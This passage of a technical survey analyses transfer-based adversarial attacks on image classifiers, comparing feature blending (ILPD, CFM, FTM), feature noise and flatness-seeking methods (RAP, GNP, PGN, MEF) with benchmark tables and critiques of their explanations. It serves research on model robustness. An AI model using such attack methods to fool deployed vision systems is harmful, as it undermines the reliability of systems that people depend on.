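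Variants with different weights do better. LGV continues training a network at a high learning rate and attacks the models produced along the way. It averages 44.4% on the same nine victims. MBA fine-tunes a network to get a distribution of plausible weights, samples models from it, and reaches 63.0%, more than the ordinary ensemble. However, it is unclear from the benchmark whether MBA started from one network or all four.

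A self-ensemble of a vision transformer is closer to a multi-layer attack. SETR adds a shared classifier after every block of the transformer, and a small module that refines the features first. Each block then gives its own prediction, and the attack can raise the loss on all of them together. This also eases the problem of scale, because every layer's features become class scores before the attack combines them. SETR averages 54.6% in the benchmark. On the seven undefended models other than ViT it reaches 62.3%, about level with SAPR (62.9%), which only shuffles the patches inside a ViT. TGR, which dampens extreme gradients, reaches 68.8% on the same models. Dividing a transformer into an ensemble is a reasonable way to attack its layers, but it hasn't proved better than modifying its gradients.

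Extra gradients are sometimes more useful on one network than on several. The ensemble of four surrogates needs four gradients per step and reaches 52.2% on the nine victims. DEM, which averages over five resized copies on ResNet-50 alone, reaches 56.9%, and BFA reaches 61.7%. Different networks and better-chosen features also seem to provide some of the same information. When He and colleagues replaced VGG-16 with an ensemble of two VGG and two ResNet models, momentum's average on five adversarially trained victims rose from 71.0% to 81.9%, but FMAA's rose only from 92.8% to 95.9%. FMAA had less room to improve, but with VGG-16 alone it already did much better than momentum with all four models.

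## What does mixing benign features into the adversarial ones do?

Feature blending keeps the surrogate's ordinary loss, unlike ILA and FIA, but changes the input to the later layers. When computing the gradient, the attacker mixes the adversarial image's features at some layer with benign features from the original image or other unaltered images. The victim model receives the adversarial image without any feature mixing, so the mixing affects only the direction of the attacker's steps.

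The simplest version is intermediate-level perturbation decay (ILPD), from Li and colleagues. With the surrogate split into h and g as before, ILPD looks for the image within ε of the original that maximises

L( g( h(x′)/γ + (1 − 1/γ) · h(x) ), y ).

With γ = 1, the mix contains no benign features and the attack is I-FGSM. With γ = 10, g receives a mix of 10% adversarial and 90% benign features. If a feature equals 5 on the original image and 9 on the adversarial one, g receives 5.4. The attack therefore has to find a change that raises the loss even at a tenth of its size.

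### The argument from drift

Li and colleagues attribute some of ILA's failures to drift away from its guide direction v, and they designed ILPD to avoid this drift. The guide raises the loss, but a direction near it may not.

They tested this on CIFAR-10 with two VGG-19 networks that shared the same h, one as the surrogate and one as the victim. They used ten steps of I-FGSM to get the guide v, and measured both networks' losses for feature changes of various lengths and at various angles to v. Of the changes that went equally far along v, those that deviated more from it gave a lower loss on the victim. ILA's own feature changes had a cosine similarity of about 0.90 with v, so their sideways part was almost half as long as their part along v. These changes did worse than shorter ones pointing exactly along v.

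Because the two networks shared h, the experiment compares only how their later layers respond. It also doesn't show that an attacker could have produced the better feature changes, since there may be no image within ε with those features. For the same reason, an attacker can't simply multiply a good guide by ten.

ILPD avoids this problem by deriving the guide from the feature change the current image achieves. The guide is 1/γ of that change, so the full change points in exactly the same direction and is γ times as long. ILPD then requires the guide to raise the loss. In the same setting, ILPD raised the victim's loss to 4.54, compared with 4.08 for ILA, although its feature changes were smaller. This supports the claim that direction matters, but it also suggests that a large feature change is less important than the design of either method implies.

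The construction guarantees the direction of the full change but not its effect. Because g is not linear, a change ten times as long may not raise the loss ten times as much, or at all. Li and colleagues acknowledge this and kept 1/γ between 0.1 and 0.5 in their main experiments.

### What the blend does to the gradient

An example with three classes shows how the blend changes the attack's direction. The gradient of the cross-entropy loss with respect to the class scores is p − y, where p lists the predicted probabilities and y has a 1 for the true class and 0 elsewhere. If class 1 is the true class, y = (1, 0, 0).

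| Where the attacker computes the gradient | Probabilities p | Gradient p − y |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial features, surrogate already fooled | (0, 1, 0) | (−1, 1, 0) |
| Blended features | (0.8, 0.12, 0.08) | (−0.2, 0.12, 0.08) |

I-FGSM soon reaches the state in the upper row. It then lowers the score of class 1 and raises that of class 2, and class 3 no longer affects the updates. This is wasteful if the victim would more readily mistake the image for class 3. At the blended point, the surrogate still favours the true class, so the attack keeps pushing towards both wrong classes. The gradient is smaller there, but this does not weaken the attack because the sign function discards the gradient's size.

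The attack usually changes the victim's predictions less than the surrogate's. If the victim's probabilities are (0.7, 0.1, 0.2), its gradient is (−0.3, 0.1, 0.2). The cosine similarity with this gradient is 0.76 for the unblended attack and 0.95 for the blended one. These probabilities are invented, but Li and colleagues explain ILPD's success the same way and found that its input gradients stay closer to the victim's.

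Like momentum's decay factor, γ moves the attack between two extremes, one of which is I-FGSM. Write d for the feature change h(x′) − h(x). If γ is very large, the blended point lies very close to h(x), and the loss there is approximately

L(g(h(x))) + (1/γ) · w · d,

where w is the gradient of the loss with respect to the features of the original image. Only w · d depends on the adversarial image, so ILPD then maximises a fixed weighted sum of feature changes, as ILA and FIA do with weights of their own. Intermediate values of γ keep the weights close to those of the original image but let them adapt as the attack proceeds. How near γ = 10 comes to the fixed-weight extreme depends on how strongly g curves.

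### How well ILPD works, and where

Li and colleagues (2023) used a ResNet-50 to make adversarial examples from 5,000 ImageNet images, with ε = 8/255, half the customary limit, and tested them on 13 victim models. ILPD had an average success rate of 57.06%, compared with 46.99% for ILA++, 46.88% for DI, 28.57% for MI-FGSM and 22.36% for I-FGSM. Adding DI's random resizing raised ILPD's average to 63.23%. Running every attack for 100 steps probably hurt I-FGSM, but that doesn't affect ILPD's ten-point lead over ILA++.

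ILPD kept its lead when the surrogate was one of three vision transformers or an MLP-Mixer, a network that uses neither convolution nor attention. The reported results for ILA++ and NAA used the best layer found for each, while ILPD used one fixed setting. ILPD still beat NAA, the stronger of the two, by 3 points with ViT as the surrogate and by 15 with Swin.

Every tested value of 1/γ below 1 improved on the unblended attack. The best value was 0.1 on ImageNet and 0.3 on CIFAR-10. Since 0.1 was the smallest value tested, an even smaller share of adversarial features might work better on ImageNet.

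ILPD also depends less on the choice of layer than other feature-level attacks. It averaged more than 53% at any of the first eleven positions in the ResNet-50. At the first position it reached 53.12%, more than any competing method in the main comparison. That is surprising because ILPD's rationale is about intermediate features, and the first layer has barely processed the image.

The first layer's success may have a simpler explanation. If h were linear, blending features would be the same as blending images, and ILPD with γ = 10 would compute its gradient at an image with a tenth of the perturbation. Every gradient would then be computed close to the original image, which agrees with the earlier proposal that directions computed there transfer best. Li and colleagues also added fresh Gaussian noise to the benign image at every step, with a standard deviation of 0.05 on the 0–1 scale,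 or about 13 on the 0–255 scale. That is close to the noise level that worked best for Wu and colleagues' input averaging. ILPD at the first layer is therefore close to averaging gradients over noisy copies of a nearly unaltered image, with one copy at each of 100 steps. Blending at the layer used in the main experiments does about four points better than blending at the first.

They added the noise for fairness, because ILA++ and NAA also alter the benign image at random. This makes the comparison with those two attacks reasonable, but the 35-point gain over I-FGSM combines the effects of blending and noise.

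### Noise without benign features

FAUG, short for feature augmentation, is a useful control because it disturbs the surrogate's features without using any benign ones. It comes from Wang, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *Improving the Transferability of Adversarial Examples by Feature Augmentation*. At one chosen layer it replaces the features f with

f + η, with η drawn from N(0, σ²I),

and otherwise runs MI-FGSM. Each step still needs only one gradient.

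Noise alone helps considerably. Wang, Yao and colleagues measured average success rates on victims, over eight surrogates, of 59.96% for FAUG and 52.39% for MI-FGSM. The gain shrinks to about two points when the base attack is stronger, such as one with variance tuning, perhaps because such attacks already average away much of the same gradient noise.

FAUG's results depend on which layer receives the noise. With a ResNet-50 as the surrogate, the average ranged from 46.57% to 61.87% across layers, and the lowest was worse than MI-FGSM without noise. The best layer was again the first convolution, where feature noise closely resembles pixel noise. With Visformer-S, the range was 37.04% to 74.24%. The researchers chose layers and noise levels by their success on the victim models, which a real attacker could not do.

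Diversifying the High-level Features (DHF) randomly adjusts features in the deeper layers and mixes them with those of the benign image when it calculates the gradient, according to Wang and colleagues' 2026 benchmark. The benchmark lets us compare the untargeted versions, with ResNet-50 as the surrogate. The last two columns exclude the surrogate.

| Attack | Change to the features | Published average (%) | Seven undefended victims (%) | Five defended victims (%) |
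|---|---|---|---|---|
| MI-FGSM | none | 38.3 | 34.3 | 31.5 |
| FAUG | random noise | 49.2 | 50.1 | 38.9 |
| DHF | random adjustment and benign features, deep layers | 49.4 | 51.2 | 36.9 |
| ILPD | fixed blend with benign features | 63.3 | 69.7 | 45.5 |

DHF does no better than noise alone, so adding benign features is not enough to explain ILPD's success. The strength of the blend may matter, and so may its depth, since ILPD works well in the earlier layers and DHF alters the later ones. On undefended victims, FAUG gains 16 points over momentum and ILPD gains 35, which suggests that blending adds something noise does not. Running ILPD at one layer with and without noise would measure that contribution directly.

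### Blending with other images

ILPD and DHF use benign features from the image under attack, while Clean Feature Mixup (CFM) mostly uses those of other images. Byun, Kwon and colleagues (2023) designed CFM for targeted attacks in *Introducing Competition to Boost the Transferability of Targeted Adversarial Examples*. They observe that many different combinations of features can lead a network to the same class. A targeted attack may settle early on a few features that influence the surrogate but that the victim may ignore.

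Their remedy is to make the perturbation compete. One kind of competitor pulls the image towards a different wrong class, and the other pulls it back towards the correct class. A perturbation that still produces the chosen class has to rely on a wider range of features. Optimising real competitors would require many extra gradients, so CFM imitates them with stored features:

1. Pass a batch of unaltered images through the surrogate once, and store their features at the fully connected layers and the deeper convolutional ones.
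2. At every attack step, select each of these layers with probability p.
3. At a selected layer, shuffle the stored features among the images in the batch and mix them in.

For image i, the mixing rule is

fᵢ′ = (1 − αᵢ) ⊙ fᵢ + αᵢ ⊙ f̄ₛ,

where f̄ₛ are the stored features that the shuffle assigned to image i, and ⊙ means multiplying matching entries. Each channel, the output of one filter, gets its own mixing ratio, drawn evenly between 0 and α_max. On ImageNet, Byun and colleagues used p = 0.1 and α_max = 0.75, so a selected layer keeps on average 62.5% of its current features. In a network with 50 such layers, about five mix features at any one step. With a batch of 20, an image gets its own features back only about one time in twenty, so nearly all the competition comes from other images.

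Admix also mixes in other images, but it mixes pixels rather than features and computes a separate gradient for every mixture. CFM needs one gradient per step. In the CFM paper's tests, the attack took 3.72 seconds per image with CFM, 3.29 seconds without it, and 9.73 seconds with Admix.

CFM works far better with resizing than alone. Byun and colleagues compared CFM with RDI, a variant of DI that always resizes the image and then returns it to its original size. They ran every attack for 300 steps at ε = 16/255, with momentum and TI's blurring, against ten victim models selected as hard to fool. One surrogate was an ordinary ResNet-50, and the other was a ResNet-50 made into a better surrogate by adversarial training on very small perturbations.

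| Added to momentum and blurring | Ordinary ResNet-50 (%) | Adversarially trained ResNet-50 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| nothing | 0.6 | 8.2 |
| CFM | 9.3 | 47.1 |
| RDI | 17.5 | 41.0 |
| CFM and RDI | 42.8 | 61.9 |

On the ordinary surrogate, combining resizing with feature mixing gives a much larger gain than the sum of their separate gains. The two evidently address different weaknesses of a targeted attack, so a CFM score means little unless the reader knows whether the attack also used resizing.

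### Does it matter that the features are benign?

Ablations of CFM, all with the adversarially trained surrogate and RDI, tested several of its components. The full method averaged 61.9%. Using one mixing ratio for all channels gave 61.0%, so the separate ratios matter little. Without the shuffle, each image could mix only with its own benign features, and the average fell to 55.7%, still almost 15 points above RDI alone.

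Another variant, which mixed in features from the other adversarial images in the batch instead of stored benign ones, averaged 59.2%. Byun and colleagues take the drop as evidence that clean features are important, but it is less than three points out of a total gain of 21. Most of CFM's benefit seems to come from interference by another image's features, benign or not.

The amount of interference matters more. With p = 0.05, raising α_max from 0.5 to 1 increased the average from 52.5% to 60.4%. With p = 0.15, the same change lowered it from 60.5% to 50.3%. Light mixing in many layers therefore works about as well as heavy mixing in few, but heavy mixing in many layers works worse than either.

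### Interference that adapts to the attack

CFM's stored features take no account of what the attack is doing. Liang, Dai and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Transferable Targeted Attacks with Feature Tuning Mixup*, argue that interference designed to counter the current perturbation should force it to become more robust. Their method, FTM, keeps CFM's mixing and adds a small learned disturbance Δz to the features. The attack and the disturbance have opposite aims:

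min over x′, max over Δz, of L(F(x′; Δz), y_target),

where F(x′; Δz) is the surrogate with the disturbance in place. The adversarial image lowers the loss for the chosen class, and the disturbance raises it.

Before any mixing, each deep layer k passes on

zₖ + β · ‖zₖ‖ · Δzₖ / ‖Δzₖ‖

instead of its features zₖ. With β = 0.01, the disturbance is always 1% as long as the feature vector. A full solution would optimise the disturbance afresh at every attack step, which would be slow. FTM carries it over from the previous step and adds the latest gradient only at the layers it has selected for mixing. One backward pass supplies the gradients for both the image and the disturbance. The disturbance is thus a running sum of gradients, like momentum, except that it works against the attack.

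A variant called FTM-E attacks two copies of the surrogate together, each with its own disturbance. The table gives Liang and colleagues' average targeted success rates, which exclude the surrogate. All four attacks include RDI, momentum and blurring. The times are for ResNet-50.

| Attack | ResNet-50 to nine convolutional victims (%) | ResNet-50 to five transformers (%) | Inception v3 to nine convolutional victims (%) | Inception v3 to five transformers (%) | Seconds per image |
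|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RDI | 44.0 | 5.7 | 4.9 | 0.7 | 1.23 |
| CFM | 72.0 | 21.8 | 32.9 | 8.9 | 1.39 |
| FTM | 75.1 | 26.7 | 36.7 | 11.5 | 1.54 |
| FTM-E | 77.4 | 29.8 | 46.2 | 15.3 | 2.92 |

Random mixing accounts for most of the improvement, and the learned disturbance adds three to five points. FTM-E takes about twice as long, so the fair comparison is with CFM on several copies of the surrogate. In that test, FTM with two copies beat CFM with five.

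How much the learned disturbance helps depends on the surrogate. In the *Supplementary Material for Improving Transferable Targeted Attacks with Feature Tuning Mixup*, FTM beats CFM by about four points with DenseNet-121 as the surrogate and by almost fifteen with LeViT, a transformer that borrows from convolutional designs. With an ordinary ViT, FTM leads by only one point on ten convolutional victims.

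The disturbance has to stay small. The attack's success rate was stable for β below 0.02 and fell sharply above 0.04. Too much mixing was even worse, and success fell almost to zero when Liang and colleagues raised p to 1, so that every eligible layer mixed in other images' features at every step. At that setting the surrogate classified only 3.8% of unaltered images correctly, so its gradients carried little information about the chosen class. With the learned disturbance alone, accuracy was 65.3% even at p = 1, and the attack remained stable.

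Accuracy starts to fall well before the collapse. At p = 0.1, the setting that transferred best, the surrogate correctly classified only 51.9% of unaltered images, and at p = 0.2 only 28.3%. A surrogate can therefore misclassify almost half of unaltered images and still produce adversarial examples that transfer better than those from an undisturbed surrogate.

### Why ILPD fails at targeted attacks

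Wang and colleagues also ran ILPD and CFM as targeted attacks. ILPD's published average success rate drops from 63.3% untargeted to 1.6% targeted, while CFM's targeted average is 37.7%. Both targeted averages include the surrogate. On the seven undefended victims alone, ILPD produces the chosen class 0.8% of the time and CFM 47.6%.

On its own surrogate, ILPD produces the chosen class for only 14.2% of images, compared with 99.1% for CFM, so poor transfer cannot fully explain its failure. Liang and colleagues argue that feature-level methods are poorly suited to targeted attacks because FIA and NAA rely on identifying the features that support the true class, and ILA needs a finished adversarial example as its guide. Neither reason applies to ILPD, which uses an ordinary loss and can target any class.

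A more likely cause is the mismatch between the features that ILPD optimises and the image's real features. Suppose that moving along some direction in feature space takes an image out of its true class at distance 2, into the chosen class from 2 to 6, and into a third class beyond 6, and that the attacker can move the features by at most 8. An ordinary targeted attack would stop near 4. With γ = 10, ILPD's g receives only a tenth of the distance. Even when the real features have moved by 8, g receives features that have moved by 0.8 and are still in the true class, so the attack keeps going to the limit. The real features end up in the third class, which is a success for an untargeted attack but a failure for a targeted one.

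This explanation is an inference that no one has tested directly, but CFM's ablations fit it. Mixing in only an image's own benign features raised targeted success from 41.0% to 55.7%, so such features do not prevent a targeted attack from working. CFM adds them at random, in a few layers and usually as the smaller share, so the surrogate often processes something close to the real adversarial features. ILPD adds them at a fixed share at every step, up to 90% in Li and colleagues' settings.

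Wang and colleagues attribute CFM's success to the features of other images, which they say keep the attack from overfitting the surrogate. In the ablation, however, mixing in other images' features scored only about six points higher than mixing in the image's own. Other differences between the attacks could also explain part of the gap in the benchmark. CFM's designers pair it with random resizing and a loss that directly raises the chosen class's score, and without resizing it did poorly on an ordinary ResNet-50. If the benchmark gave these additions to CFM but not to ILPD, the comparison overstates the effect of blending. Running ILPD with the same loss and resizing, and with γ much closer to 1, would show how much of its failure comes from the fixed blend.

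## Is there one reason why all four techniques help?

Momentum, input averaging, multi-layer attacks and feature blending change different parts of the calculation, but researchers explain their gains in similar terms. There are three main explanations. The first treats an attack as a kind of training and poor transfer as overfitting. The second is that an attack transfers when the surrogate's gradient points the same way as the victim's. The third is that adversarial examples transfer when they lie where the surrogate's loss is high and flat.

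### Attacks as a kind of training

Lin and colleagues turned the overfitting analogy into a recipe. Engineers improve a model's performance on new data with better optimisers and with data augmentation. If the adversarial image corresponds to the model and the surrogate to its training data, an attacker should have the same two options. Momentum and Nesterov's look-ahead count as better optimisers. The counterpart of extra training data is extra surrogates, which model augmentation derives from a single network. Lin and colleagues required the transformation T to preserve the loss:

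L(f(T(x)), y) ≈ L(f(x), y) for any image x.

They checked this for brightness on 1,000 ImageNet images and four networks. The average loss barely changed when they multiplied the pixel values by factors from 0.1 to 1.3. The faintest copy in their attack, SI, uses a factor of 1/16, which is below that range.

If the analogy holds, augmentations that reduce overfitting in training should also improve transfer. Yun and colleagues tested 46 of them, most of which no one had tried in an attack. Simple colour changes, such as converting to greyscale, worked about as well as the best existing transformations, and adding another augmentation to the combination rarely reduced transfer. Their best combination averaged a 91.8% success rate against adversarially trained ImageNet models, compared with at most 82.5% for earlier attacks. These results are good evidence for the augmentation half of the analogy.

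The optimiser half fits less well. A better optimiser helps training by lowering the training loss, but I-FGSM already fools the surrogate almost every time. The stronger optimisers APGD and AutoAttack transferred no better than I-FGSM. With only one surrogate to learn from, a better optimiser might even overfit sooner. Momentum helps most when an attack runs for too many steps, so it is more like a guard against overfitting than a faster optimiser.

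Lin and colleagues applied model augmentation to inputs, but the idea extends to features, since a surrogate with altered features is also a different model. Without its added noise, ILPD preserves the loss exactly on the original image, because blending h(x) with itself gives h(x). FTM, the version of feature mixing with a learned disturbance, is far from preserving the loss. At the mixing rate that transferred best, its surrogate misclassified almost half of unaltered images. Preserving the loss is therefore not necessary for transfer, and the analogy gives no other rule for how strong an alteration should be.

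### Gradient alignment

The effect of a step on the victim can be calculated directly. Let a be the surrogate's input gradient and b the victim's. If the victim's loss is roughly linear over a step of α · sign(a), it rises by

α · Σᵢ sign(aᵢ) · bᵢ.

Suppose a = (0.6, −0.2, 0.1) and b = (0.5, 0.3, 0.2). The signs of a are (+, −, +), so the gain is α · (0.5 − 0.3 + 0.2) = 0.4α. An attacker who knew b would gain 1.0α. The wrong sign on the second pixel value reduces the gain by 0.6α, twice the size of the victim's gradient entry for that value.

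Researchers usually measure alignment by cosine similarity, which is 0.66 here, but it can poorly predict the gain from a sign step. If the middle entry of a were 0.01, the cosine similarity would be 0.86 and the gain 1.0α. If it were −0.01, the similarity would still be 0.85, but the gain would fall back to 0.4α. A tiny error in a small entry that flips its sign can therefore reduce the gain as much as a large error, which is a good reason to average out gradient noise before taking signs.

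Li and colleagues measured how closely the surrogate's and victim's gradients aligned during I-FGSM attacks on ten pairs of VGG-19 networks. They used 100 steps of ε/100 so that the attack would not reach the perturbation limit ε early. After the first few steps, the two gradients pointed in increasingly different directions.

The swapping experiment replaced parts of the surrogate's gradient calculation with the victim's. Replacing the gradient at the output, p − y, helped more in the early steps, while replacing the pattern of active units helped slightly more at the end.

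Li and colleagues suggest there may be a vicious circle. The first step makes the surrogate's prediction more wrong than the victim's. The two models' values of p − y then differ, so the next step works less well on the victim, and the predictions move further apart.

The swaps are stronger evidence than a correlation because they show how transfer changes when the gradient is changed. But some improvement was to be expected, since an attacker who replaced every part of the gradient with the victim's would be running I-FGSM on the victim. Gradient alignment comes close to describing transfer itself, and it doesn't explain why a technique improves alignment. The finding that alignment declines during the attack is more informative.

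ILPD slows that decline by computing the gradient at features close to those of the original image. In the VGG-19 tests, its gradients stayed better aligned than I-FGSM's, especially after the first 20 steps, and its success rate was four percentage points higher after 100 steps. Li and colleagues also show that ILA approximately replaces the gradient at the current features with the gradient at the original ones. ILA++ and NAA do roughly the same when run without random noise or augmentation.

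LinBP addresses only the activation pattern, by treating every unit in the later layers as active when it computes the gradient. In Li and colleagues' ImageNet tests, it averaged 41.2%, compared with 22.4% for I-FGSM and 57.1% for ILPD. Differences in activation therefore seem to matter on ImageNet too, although LinBP does not make the surrogate's pattern match the victim's.

The decline in alignment may also explain why the early gradients that momentum preserves are useful. A direct test would measure whether the running sum of gradients is closer to the victim's gradient than the latest gradient is.

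### Why transfer is not symmetric

Two networks can be equally similar in both directions and still transfer very unequally. Wu and colleagues measured these success rates at ε = 15:

| Surrogate | Victim | FGSM (%) | I-FGSM, five steps (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-121 | VGG-13 | 47.6 | 58.7 |
| VGG-13 | DenseNet-121 | 19.1 | 15.9 |

They concluded that similar decision boundaries cannot fully explain transfer, because similarity is symmetric. Cosine similarity clearly cannot fully explain the FGSM results either, because both attacks compute their gradients at the same original image, which makes the cosine similarity identical in the two directions.

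However, the gain from a sign step depends on which network is the surrogate and which is the victim. If the two networks in the earlier example swap roles, the gain is 0.6 − 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.5 out of a possible 0.9. The gain also grows with the size of the victim's gradient, so some victims are easier to fool at the same level of alignment. *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* (Demontis et al., 2019) accordingly treats the size of the victim's input gradient as a separate factor, along with gradient alignment and the variability of the surrogate's loss.

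DenseNet-121 and VGG-13 are about equally easy to fool, so a more sensitive victim does not seem to explain this pair. I-FGSM examples from ResNet-18 fooled DenseNet-121 on 49.2% of images and VGG-13 on 58.0%. For examples from ResNet-101, the rates were 46.9% and 41.6%. VGG-13 is a poor surrogate for networks of other designs, although its examples fooled VGG-16 90.7% of the time.

Gradient noise in VGG-13 could be part of the reason, but removing it does not close the gap between the two directions. With 100 gradients per image, the gap was 38 points without averaging over noisy copies, and must still have been more than 20 points with averaging.

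Wu and colleagues found a similar asymmetry between shallow and deep networks on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. FGSM examples from a network with two hidden layers fooled a network with eight on 49.4% of images, compared with 29.2% in the other direction. A network with no hidden layers was the best surrogate, with success rates of 62.9% to 64.4%. Deeper networks may have noisier gradients, but Wu and colleagues could not fully explain the pattern.

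The training analogy allows for asymmetry, since a model can learn more from one dataset than from another, but it does not predict which surrogate will be better. An explanation based on the shape of the surrogate's loss might predict this.

### Flatness

Suppose the surrogate's loss has a sharp peak of height 5 that falls by 4 per unit of distance, and a broad peak of height 4 that falls by 0.5. If the victim's loss has the same shape but is shifted by one unit, an example at the top of the sharp peak has a loss of 1 on the victim, and an example at the top of the broad peak has a loss of 3.5. The second example is a much stronger attack on the victim, even though its loss on the surrogate is lower. The idea that broad peaks transfer better comes from training, where models whose loss changes little when their weights change tend to do better on new data.

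Qin, Fan and colleagues (2022), in *Boosting the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks with Reverse Adversarial Perturbation*, built this into an attack called RAP. For untargeted attacks it solves

max over x′, min over n, of L(x′ + n, y),

where n can change each pixel value by up to 12 or 16 on the 0–255 scale. At every step, ten small inner steps look for the n that undoes the attack most effectively. RAP then computes the gradient at x′ + n and uses it to update x′. Qin and colleagues ran the attack for 400 steps and left out the search for n in the first 100, because it slightly reduced transfer early on. That comes to about 3,400 gradients per image.

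The GNP attack penalises steepness instead. Wu, Luo and Wunsch (2023), in *GNP Attack*, maximise

L(x′, y) − λ · ‖∇ₓL(x′, y)‖₂.

The gradient of the penalty depends on how the input gradient changes from point to point, which is expensive to compute exactly. GNP estimates it from a second gradient, taken a short distance r further up the slope. If g₁ is the gradient at the current image and g₂ the one further up, the attack follows the sign of

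(1 + β) · g₁ − β · g₂, with β = λ/r.

With ResNet-50 as the surrogate, ε = 8/255 and 100 steps, GNP raised the average success rate on ten victim models from 27.5% to 54.0% for I-FGSM and from 38.5% to 52.2% for MI-FGSM.

*Boosting Adversarial Transferability by Achieving Flat Local Maxima* (Ge, Liu and colleagues, 2023) introduces PGN, which applies a similar penalty at 20 random neighbours of the current image and averages the results. Each neighbour can differ from the current image by up to 3ε, or 48, in each pixel value. For each neighbour, PGN takes the mean of two gradients, one computed at the neighbour and the other slightly down the slope from it.

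MEF first appeared under the name NCS. Qiu, Duan and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Adversarial Transferability Through Neighborhood Conditional Sampling*, look for images whose neighbours have a high average loss and a low spread:

(average loss) − λ · (standard deviation of the loss).

MEF also uses 20 random neighbours, up to 2ε away, and is meant to move each one to a point where the attack does worse before computing its gradient. It chooses the direction from gradients saved at earlier steps, so the move needs no extra gradient calculations. Qiu and colleagues prove that RAP and PGN are special cases of MEF. It becomes RAP when it uses one neighbour and a search range as large as the sampling range, and PGN when it does no search and the sampling range is small.

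### Flatness or averaging?

PGN and MEF both average over neighbours, and averaging improves transfer even without an explicit flatness term. The table uses results from the 2026 benchmark by Wang and colleagues, and its gradient counts are for the settings in the original papers. IE-FGSM is a useful control for GNP. It averages the gradient at the current image with the gradient at a point further up the slope.

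| Attack | Flatness term | Average over random neighbours | Gradients per step | Published average (%) | Seven undefended victims (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MI-FGSM | no | no | 1 | 38.3 | 34.3 |
| IE-FGSM | no | no | 2 | 43.1 | 42.1 |
| GNP | yes | no | 2 | 43.6 | 42.7 |
| VMI-FGSM | no | yes | 21 | 52.7 | 54.6 |
| RAP | yes | no | 11 after the late start | 53.6 | 58.4 |
| GRA | no | yes | 21 | 67.9 | 71.7 |
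| PGN | yes | yes | 40 | 70.6 | 75.7 |
| MEF | yes | yes | 20 | 77.5 | 86.7 |

PGN beats momentum by 41 points on the undefended victims but beats GRA by only four, and it needs almost twice as many gradients as GRA. Ge and colleagues' own tests also suggest that the penalty accounts for the smaller part of PGN's gain. When they used one random neighbour per step, which involves no averaging, the penalty raised average success by 5.3 points for I-FGSM and 7.2 for MI-FGSM. The full PGN attack beat MI-FGSM by an average of 39 points on six victims when Inception v3 was the surrogate.

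The penalty still seems to help adversarial examples transfer. Ge and colleagues compared the faster estimate with an exact calculation that took nine times as long as plain I-FGSM. Across four victim models, the average attack success rate was 30.1% with I-FGSM, 39.2% with the estimate and 40.5% with the exact penalty.

Comparing GNP with IE-FGSM raises a doubt about why such a penalty helps. Both attacks use a gradient g₁ and a second gradient g₂ taken further up the slope. IE-FGSM adds half of the change, g₂ − g₁, to g₁, while GNP at its standard setting subtracts 0.8 of it. Despite these opposite corrections, their results are within a point of each other. The comparison is not exact because the attacks may take g₂ at different distances, but having a second gradient could matter more than seeking flatness.

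RAP uses one deliberately chosen neighbour per step, so averaging cannot explain its 24-point lead over momentum, but alignment might. The neighbour is an image on which the attack is partly undone, so RAP, like ILPD, computes its gradient at a less adversarial point. To first order, GNP's penalty does the same. It subtracts the change in the gradient further up the slope, which estimates the gradient slightly further down. Measuring how well RAP's gradients match the victim model's would help to separate the two explanations.

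MEF is the most promising case for flatness, since it beats GRA by 15 points with almost the same number of gradients. But the flatness term itself is very unlikely to explain that lead. Qiu and colleagues set λ to α/T, which is about 0.0006 on the 0–1 scale, so a standard deviation of 1 lowers the objective by only 0.0006. The other flatness-based explanation is that MEF moves its samples to points with lower loss, but the formula does not guarantee this. In the recommended version, the second step moves every neighbour up the previous gradient, which would normally raise the loss. MEF's advantage may instead come from how it spreads its samples.

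The definition of flatness is also unsettled. *Beyond Deceptive Flatness* (2025) distinguishes flatness in the loss from flatness in its gradient. For example, a ripple of 0.01 · sin(1000x) changes the loss by at most 0.02, but its slope reaches 10. Such a ripple would barely affect RAP's objective but would noticeably increase a gradient penalty. *Beyond Deceptive Flatness* argues that regions where the loss is nearly flat but its gradient is not cause overfitting to the surrogate.

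*Enhancing Adversarial Transferability by Balancing Exploration and Exploitation with Gradient-Guided Sampling* points out that flatness helps only if the loss is also high. An unaltered image that the surrogate classifies correctly with near-certainty can lie in a very flat region, but its loss is close to zero.

Plots show that the loss is flatter around finished RAP and PGN examples than around those from older attacks. Qin and colleagues moved the examples along random directions, and Ge and colleagues plotted the loss along two random directions for each of two images. An image of 299 by 299 pixels has 268,203 values, so a few random directions can easily miss the steep ones.

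### A theoretical bound

Ge and colleagues acknowledged that the link between flatness and transfer lacked a theory. Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Seeking Flat Minima over Diverse Surrogates for Improved Adversarial Transferability*, supply a bound. They imagine one distribution of possible surrogates and another of possible victims. The risk R of an adversarial example is its average failure over a distribution, so the attacker wants it to be low. Their result has the form

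R(victims) ≤ max R(K surrogates, at x′ + e) + D/c₁ + c₂r + C.

The first term on the right is the worst risk over all points within a distance ρ of x′. It is small if the attack succeeds on the surrogates and continues to succeed nearby, which is where flatness enters. D measures how far the surrogates and victims differ in their response to adversarial examples, r is an upper limit on the example's surrogate risk, and c₁ and c₂ are constants. C allows for having only K surrogates and contains

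√((log(K/δ) + further positive terms) / (2(K − 1))).

The theorem assumes that the attacker draws the K surrogates independently from the surrogate distribution, and it holds with probability 1 − δ over that draw.

With one surrogate, as in most published experiments, the formula for C divides by zero, so the bound guarantees nothing. With two surrogates and 95% confidence, log(K/δ) alone makes C about 1.36. If the loss lies between 0 and 1, as the simplest version of the theorem requires, a bound above 1 is also no guarantee.

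D is a more basic problem. In that simplest version, D is the largest gap between the surrogates' and victims' average losses over all perturbations that fool the surrogates well enough, whether flat or sharp. A single perturbation that fools every surrogate and no victim pushes D to its maximum, even if it is nothing like the one the attacker uses. The theorem therefore shows that flatness can contribute to a guarantee when surrogates and victims already respond similarly, but it doesn't show that flat examples transfer better when the models respond differently.

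Zheng and colleagues conclude that an attacker needs both flatness and varied surrogates. Their attack uses ordinary and adversarially trained versions of both convolutional and transformer-like networks as surrogates, and gives each one its own reverse perturbation. They report that the varied surrogates and the reverse perturbations both contribute to the attack's success.

### Which explanation fits which technique?

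Zheng and colleagues' framework attributes the techniques' success to more than one cause. It places momentum, variance tuning, ILA, FIA and NAA among methods that reduce the surrogate risk, and RAP, PGN and MEF among those that add a flatness term. It puts input transformations such as DI and Admix in a separate group that narrows the gap between surrogates and victims. Momentum's place in the first group is doubtful, because I-FGSM already leaves almost no failures on the surrogate for momentum to remove.

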